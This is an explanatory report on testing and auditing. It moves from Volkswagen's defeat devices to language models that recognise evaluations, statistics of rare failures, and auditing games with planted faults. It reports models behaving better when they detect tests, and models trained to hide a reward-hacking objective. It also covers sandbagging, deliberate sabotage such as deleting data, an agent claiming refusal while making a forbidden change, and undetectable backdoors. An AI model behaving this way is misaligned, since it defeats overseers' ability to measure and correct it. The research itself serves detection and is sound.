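European regulators were preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia measurements with European data, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in total. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission group that was adding road tests to type approval, the process by which authorities clear a model for sale. These tests, called Real Driving Emissions, began in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather make the speed profile different on every trip, so a stored profile is little help to software trying to recognise a test.

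Regulation (EU) 2018/858 also introduced a minimum number of checks on vehicles already on the market. Each member state must make at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, and no fewer than five. A country with two million registrations must make at least 50 checks, spread over hundreds of models and several kinds of requirement. Testing even one car per model can expose a design fault if the test conditions are right.

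Europe uses a sequential plan to check in-service conformity, which means that cars in customers' hands still meet the emissions limits. The tester uses the results so far to decide whether to pass the model, fail it or test another car. The European procedure has its own decision table. In a simplified plan with invented thresholds, the tester adds one point for each car that meets the limits and subtracts one for each car that does not. The model passes at +3 and fails at −3.

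Suppose the first car exceeds the limit, the second meets it, and the next three exceed it. The score goes from −1 to 0, then to −1, −2 and −3, so the model fails after five cars. The tester needs many cars only when the results are mixed. If a fraction q of cars would exceed the limit in this test, the probability that the model fails is q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³). This is about 0.1% when q is 10% and about 98% when q is 80%.

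A model with Volkswagen's software would have passed after three cars on FTP-75 in the laboratory, where q would have been about zero, and failed after three on a varied road route, where q would have been close to one. The plan reduces the number of cars the tester needs, but it cannot correct a poor choice of test conditions.

A later ICCT report reviewed tests of European diesels built before road testing began in 2017, including 1,400 tests by government authorities. It set a threshold above which NOx levels suggest a defeat device. Depending on the group, 77% to 100% of results were above that threshold. These results are strong grounds for examining the software, though high emissions alone do not prove that the software recognises tests.

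### Language models that recognise tests

Developers test a language model by giving it questions or simulated tasks and grading what it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish such tests from real use. Recognising a test is separate from behaving differently during it, as with the diesel software, and an auditor needs evidence of both.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both scores show that many tests are easy to tell apart from real use.

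In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers looked for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In one experimental training run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test than when they do not. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in use.

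System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe the same difficulty. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model's output included remarks about being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo found so many such remarks in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

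If a model can recognise tests, its measured failure rate can differ from its rate in real use. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of tests, misbehaving at rate r₁ in those and at rate r₀ in the others. The measured rate is then a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀. If r₁ is 1%, r₀ is 10% and the model recognises half the tests, the tester measures 5.5%, while the rate in real use is 10% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. For Volkswagen's software, a was close to 1 and r₁ was close to 0.

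Estimating *a* is difficult because a model may distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it, and a remark about being tested does not prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently.

The main difference from the Volkswagen case is where the switch comes from. Volkswagen's engineers chose its conditions and stored them as curves, which investigators could find and compare with published test cycles. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests. In that case there is no list of test profiles to find, and the cues the model responds to may be spread across many of its weights. Researchers can practise on models they have planted a fault in, but in an ordinary model they do not know which cue to look for.

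Auditors can make tests more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. The second is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. It is harder, though, because the Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit on most roads, while a model may misbehave in only one conversation in a million.

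## Estimating a language model's rare failures from a small sample

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions a day. A harmful answer that comes up once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test, yet at a billion queries a day, users would receive about a thousand such answers daily. An auditor who sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. With more information about each query, the auditor can also try to predict failures that the test was too small to show.

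### What a clean test proves

If each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who sees none can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest p not ruled out is the 95% upper limit U, which satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − U) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When U is small, log(1 − U) is close to −U, so U ≈ 3/n.

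After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. The approximation 3/n is still good at 50 trials, where it gives 6% and the exact formula gives 5.8%. A single failure among the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The limit requires independent trials, and 25 rewordings of one question, or 25 patients from one hospital, may amount to far fewer than 25 independent trials. The hospital problem is a difficulty in judging the Epic sepsis model.

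In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

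This is the best case because it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But large numbers of cars would then already be on public roads, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that nobody may be able to gauge their safety accurately before then.

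Software engineers had met this problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that statistical testing of life-critical software would take impractically long. To verify a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours, for example, a tester needs three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one copy or 34 years on 10,000 copies. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers fix faults, did not remove the need for excessive testing.

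*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that critical software often needs reliability at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

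### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound does not use anything the auditor knew before the test. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts instead from an expert's claim about the failure probability and the expert's confidence in that claim. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea by taking the few things the expert is willing to state and assuming the worst about the rest of the prior.

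Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most u, one in a million. The expert can justify a probability θ that the rate is at most ε, one in ten million. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts probability θ at exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above u, where an unacceptable model is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the auditor's confidence that the rate is at most u is

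θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^n].

If θ is 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean trials, compared with three million under the 3/n bound. If θ is 0.5, the auditor needs about 3.3 million, and if θ is 0.1, about 5.7 million. The method therefore reduces the testing needed only when the expert already has good grounds for confidence from a source other than the test.

For conventional software, the grounds for confidence in a low failure rate might be a mathematical proof about part of the code, or the record of earlier products from the same development process. Both are weaker for a language model, because it has no complete specification to prove anything against and new training can change any of its behaviour. An expert who claims 90% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in ten million would find it hard to explain where the 90% came from.

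### Measuring near misses

Two queries may both produce a harmless answer in a test, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, used this difference to predict failures that had not yet occurred. They measured each query's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the specified behaviour. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

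The most dangerous queries usually account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore studied the top 1/n quantile, Q_p(n), which is the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of queries reach or exceed. It is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A tester can roughly estimate Q_p(1,000) from 1,000 queries, but has to extrapolate to estimate Q_p(100,000).

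To do this, they converted each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. A higher p always gives a higher score. The score is 0.37 when p is one half, −2.63 when p is one in a million, and −3.83 when p is 10^−20, so a huge range of small probabilities fits into a few units. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The central assumption is that for high scores the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

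log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b by least squares to only the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the upper tail falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line. The argument for preferring this family is looser. It is an analogy between searching through more queries and training a model for longer, which reduces the model's error in a regular way.

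At the top 1/n quantile, S equals 1/n by definition. If Q_ψ(n) is the score at that quantile, then

−log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, so Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b in this last formula, which does not follow from the equation before it. The tester converts the score back into a probability using Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))). Substituting the formula for the score gives −log Q_p(n) = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a). This is a power law, and because a is negative, the forecast probability rises towards 1 as n grows.

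### A worked forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten highest scores among 1,000 test queries give a = −4 and b = −14.64. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the score is −(11.51 − 14.64)/(−4), or −0.78. This score corresponds to an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(0.78)), or about 0.11.

| Number of queries n | Score at the top 1/n | Elicitation probability at the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|
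| 100 | −2.51 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | −0.78 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.21 | 0.29 |

The row for 1,000 queries is a useful check on the formula because it describes the test itself. With the sign printed in the paper, the formula would give 0.995 for that row instead of 0.001.

On this line, the average elicitation probability over all queries is about one in 100,000. A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and could then claim only that the failure rate was below 0.3%. The forecast is much more informative because it gives about a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 queries and predicts that the worst query will elicit a harmful answer about one time in nine.

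But the forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from just ten points. If the line still passes through the value for 1,000 queries, changing a to −3 raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.11 to 0.23, and changing a to −5 lowers it to 0.06.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, write 100,000 queries about each one. They then tested how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both were to produce a particular sentence containing harmful instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true value.

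They also tried a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones. It is called log-normal because it makes −log p log-normally distributed. The errors below are in powers of ten, so 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
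| Highest elicitation probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore usually fairly good and occasionally very bad, and a developer cannot tell in advance which kind of forecast it has. Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000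 were within a factor of ten.

Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method tends to forecast too high instead. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 also cut its average error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

The fixed sentence was a convenient substitute, because a developer wants to know how likely a model is to give the instructions in any wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

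Another experiment estimated how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would need a forecast when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

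These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive.

### Estimating the risk of one query

The forecasts need an accurate elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring small probabilities by sampling is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. When the researchers took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully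 at least once, and Qwen 64%.

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. The tester samples answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each answer by the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the altered model would. The average weight across all answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's p.

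Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

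To make the altered model, the researchers measured the average difference between the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to its activity as it answered. If the altered model is too different from the original, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. So they blended the two models, or switched back to the original after the first part of an answer, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

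The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it on a commercial model. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Ordinary sampling cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues give one query a probability of 5 × 10^−12, but their comparison used only 10,000 answers per query.

### When users ask different questions

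Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell tests from real use in an experiment by Needham and colleagues. If both had come from the same distribution, no model could have done better than guessing.

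Even small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of about one in a million on Microsoft's Phi-4, and one rewording raised it to 19%. A test that covers the right topics can therefore still miss most of the risk if it leaves out such wordings.

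Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. But they randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. If they divided individual rewordings rather than whole questions, almost every question in the deployment also had a version in the test, which is about as favourable as conditions for prediction can be.

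Changes in how people use a model can easily add more risk than the straight line predicts. In the worked example above, the developer expected about one harmful answer in 100,000 queries. Suppose that after release one query in 1,000 comes from a new use that the test did not cover, and that these queries have an average elicitation probability of 10%. They add about ten harmful answers per 100,000 queries, and fitting the line more carefully would not have predicted them. Adversaries make this worse because they look for queries that produce harmful answers and then repeat them.

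A developer can partly check the assumption by training a classifier to distinguish test queries from recent real ones. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the two sets differ, though perhaps in a harmless way. A more direct check is to measure the elicitation probabilities of the first 10,000 real queries after release and compare the highest with the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would include new kinds of query as they appear. This is a form of fleet-wide monitoring, and it can give a warning before the first harmful answer.

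### Repeated runs of the same agent task

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as changing records in a company database. Its behaviour can vary between runs, as a chatbot's answers do, but each run takes longer and the agent's mistakes may be hard to undo. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated business system, repeating each task at least eight times from the same starting point. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded any serious change the agent had no authority to make.

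Some models did damage on some tasks, but none did so on every run of a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made an unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs of one task. An auditor who ran that task once would have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of n independent runs is 0.9^n. This is 90% for one run, 59% for five and 35% for ten. An auditor needs 29 runs of each task for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, because log 0.05/log 0.9 is about 28.4. For 20 tasks, that is 580 runs.

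Khurdi's broader figures are less certain. Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development stage, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average. In the confirmatory stage, which used three models not used to develop the tasks, the average was 57.5%. That figure comes from only five combinations, and Khurdi had decided in advance that confirmation required at least eight. Both averages also leave out combinations in which damage was so rare that it never appeared.

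The claim that no task fails every time has a similar weakness. One clean run proves that a particular model does not always fail a particular task. But none of the five damaging combinations of model and task failed every time, and with a sample that small, the exact 95% upper limit for the share that always fail is 45%. (The 3/n approximation is poor with so few trials and gives 60%.) Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage often but not always, so the rates do not measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

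The study is strongest on how auditors should recognise a failure. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama-3.3-70B output a refusal to make a forbidden change but made the change anyway. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. Missed failures also increase the number of runs needed. If a grader notices only half of the failures, a fault that occurs in 10% of runs appears to occur in 5%, and the auditor needs 59 runs instead of 29.

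### Audits that change course

These calculations all assume that the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance. In practice, auditors often look at early results, concentrate on whatever seems weak, and stop when they have seen enough, which can badly distort ordinary statistics. Suppose a model fails on average once in 1,000 queries, so that a batch of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A developer who runs ten batches and reports only the best one has about a 40% chance of reporting no failures.

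Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed tests that remain valid however the auditor chooses cases and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor in effect bets against a claim about the model, such as that it is at least 80% accurate on every sizeable group of queries. Suppose the auditor suspects that accuracy on one group is only 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer from that group doubles the stake (0.4/0.2), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6/0.8).

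If the model's accuracy is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75, which is 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. A stake with no expected growth has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. Five wrong answers and one right one are enough, because they bring the stake to 24. The auditor can also switch groups at any time, because the claim covers all of them.

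Zhou and colleagues treat passing a model as rejecting the claim that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the budget runs out. An auditor can therefore stop early after finding a fault, but has to finish the search before passing the model.

A pass also proves little if the search was poor. In experiments on a model deliberately made worse at chemistry questions, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed the model. Adaptive audits did better, and an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. But these failures affected at least 5% of queries, so the method does not make one-in-a-million failures easier to find.

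### Choosing the sample and the burden of proof

Random sampling from real use is the simplest way to estimate how often users will meet a failure, and both the 3/n bound and the straight-line forecast depend on it. But it yields few queries from small groups. If 1% of queries are medical, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if all 30 answers are clean, the failure rate for medical queries could still be as high as 9.5%. With stratified sampling, the auditor chooses how many queries to take from each group. If 1,000 of the 3,000 are medical and all 1,000 answers are clean, the upper limit for that group falls to 0.3%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor has to weight each group's rate by its share of real use.

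Adversarial sampling searches for queries that make the model fail. It can find faults that random queries almost never trigger, such as those researchers have deliberately hidden in models, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss common ones by searching the wrong queries. An auditor with a limited budget could reasonably use adversarial search to find possible failures, then random or stratified sampling to estimate how often they occur.

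The auditor also has to decide whether the model must be proved safe or proved unsafe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, and the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which stands until there is enough evidence against it. The choice of hypothesis can reverse the verdict. Suppose the permitted failure rate is one in 1,000 and a model answers 300 random queries without a failure. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is safe, it passes, because the auditor has no evidence against it. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, it fails, because 300 clean answers only show a failure rate below 1%, and the developer needs about 3,000.

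Presuming that a model is dangerous rather than safe makes a dangerous model less likely to reach users, but makes a good one more likely to be delayed by further tests. When one failure could help somebody make a weapon, delaying a good model is clearly the less harmful error, so the developer should carry the burden of proof. For an agent that sorts office records, where staff can find and reverse most mistakes, a regulator could reasonably accept a smaller test and rely more on monitoring after release.

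## Auditing models with deliberately hidden faults

When an audit of a language model finds nothing, either the model is sound or the audit missed something, and the auditor usually cannot tell which. To measure how good an audit is, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. Researchers call this exercise an auditing game. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

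Because the researchers know which models are faulty, they can measure the detection rate, the share of faulty models that the auditors catch. If they also include sound models, they can measure how often the auditors raise a false alarm. Both figures are needed because an auditor could get a perfect detection rate by flagging every model.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed to score well on the measure that training rewards, whether or not it did what its developers wanted. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human auditing teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

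Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the teams were equally skilled and equipped, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The researchers cannot narrow it by repeating the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

An AI agent can restart an audit any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested an agent on the same game, letting it talk to the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which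 conclusion was right. These rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop it.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Testing an audit method on one model does not show whether it works on other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, using four training methods for each, which gave 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, some of the models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

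Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model on either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Before this second step, models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of attempts to make them, and models trained on documents in about 51%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

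An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. It ended each run with up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the audited model. In some runs it could also prefill the model's answer by writing the opening words, have the model continue raw text, or have it write the user's next message.

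| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, user messages or prefilling, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text continuation, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
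| Answers from the model with its internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three sampling techniques made almost no difference until a second model supplied them with many varied prompts, so sampling more conditions helped here too.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden fault, and the auditing agent knows this, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms. The agent also gets ten guesses, which makes its task easier than deciding whether to block a release.

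### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Two other games included sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. Two of the five models performed worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were sound, but the researchers had given two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms.

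The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours querying the models and examining their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. They flagged all three sound models, and the only model they recommended for release was one of the two sandbagging models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

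Further training was nevertheless the most useful technique. Training on one correct answer to a test question brought both sandbagging models back to full performance on that test. But it also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can therefore remove this kind of fault more reliably than an auditor can detect it. Taylor and colleagues point out that one team auditing ten models (five in this game and five in a practice game) is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

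Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, reported a much better result on an easier problem. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for each of two models without the sabotage training. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

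The automated tool alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but their average scores looked no worse than those of the sound models, and its summaries omitted the conversations that contained the sabotage. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages are a poor way to look for rare failures, and an audit can miss a fault even after collecting decisive evidence of it.

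### Queries, internals and training data

An outside auditor may only be able to query a model, while a developer can also examine its internals and training data. On AuditBench, access to internals helped most with models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On those models, the five tools that used internals succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, these tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat.

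The best tool also depended on the behaviour. In one version of the model with planted scepticism about laws to regulate AI, chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can label, raised this to 8 because the features it listed concerned AI regulation. Two of the query tools raised it to 15. No internals tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but having the model write user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

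Extra access should never make an auditor worse off, because the auditor can ignore it. The lower scores came from how the agents used their tools. Agents that had access to text continuation did not use it in two thirds of runs. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Models that had been shifted towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agents followed false leads. Good evidence also did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. In one case, evidence from the model's internals pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed that the model was writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem.

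In the sandbagging game, the auditors used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. The probes correctly indicated deception in a model that the auditors had cleared after reading its answers. But they also gave false alarms about the harmless oddities, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

Searching the training data is the least tested auditing method. Anthropic found that its agent needed both this search and the internals tools to do well at the hidden-objective game. The AuditBench agent could not search the training data, and the rules of the sandbagging game did not let auditors see it. The case for giving auditors the data therefore rests largely on one model. The case is still strong for faults that come from particular documents, because a search can find those documents without triggering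 the fault.

### Faults that no practical audit can detect

Better auditing tools cannot find every hidden fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier.

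Their first theorem concerns an auditor who can only send queries. It assumes, as much of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Under that assumption, a dishonest company can add an undetectable backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure. The auditor cannot find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. The 3/n bound still holds for the altered classifier, since ordinary applicants would almost never trigger the fault, but a low failure rate on random inputs does not protect against somebody who has the key.

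The second theorem covers an auditor who also has the weights and the training data. It applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, and it relies on stronger assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. For these networks, the auditor still cannot detect the backdoor, even if the company ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The theorem does not extend to large language models, and neither theorem implies that accidental faults are undetectable.

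The bank still has some defences. It could require proof that the company trained the classifier as agreed, and supply the random numbers itself. This adds a lot of computation and works only if the bank can specify the whole training procedure. The bank could also average the classifier's output over many slightly altered copies of each application, which neutralises a backdoor if the bank knows how large an alteration the key-holder can make. Further training is less dependable than the sandbagging game suggests, because the paper also proves that a dishonest company can build a network that ordinary further training leaves unchanged.

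Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and has the program compute 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two answers. Each step has about a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong when asked directly. The method relies on the structure of addition. The paper extends it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial, but answering questions in ordinary language has no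 obvious structure of this kind.

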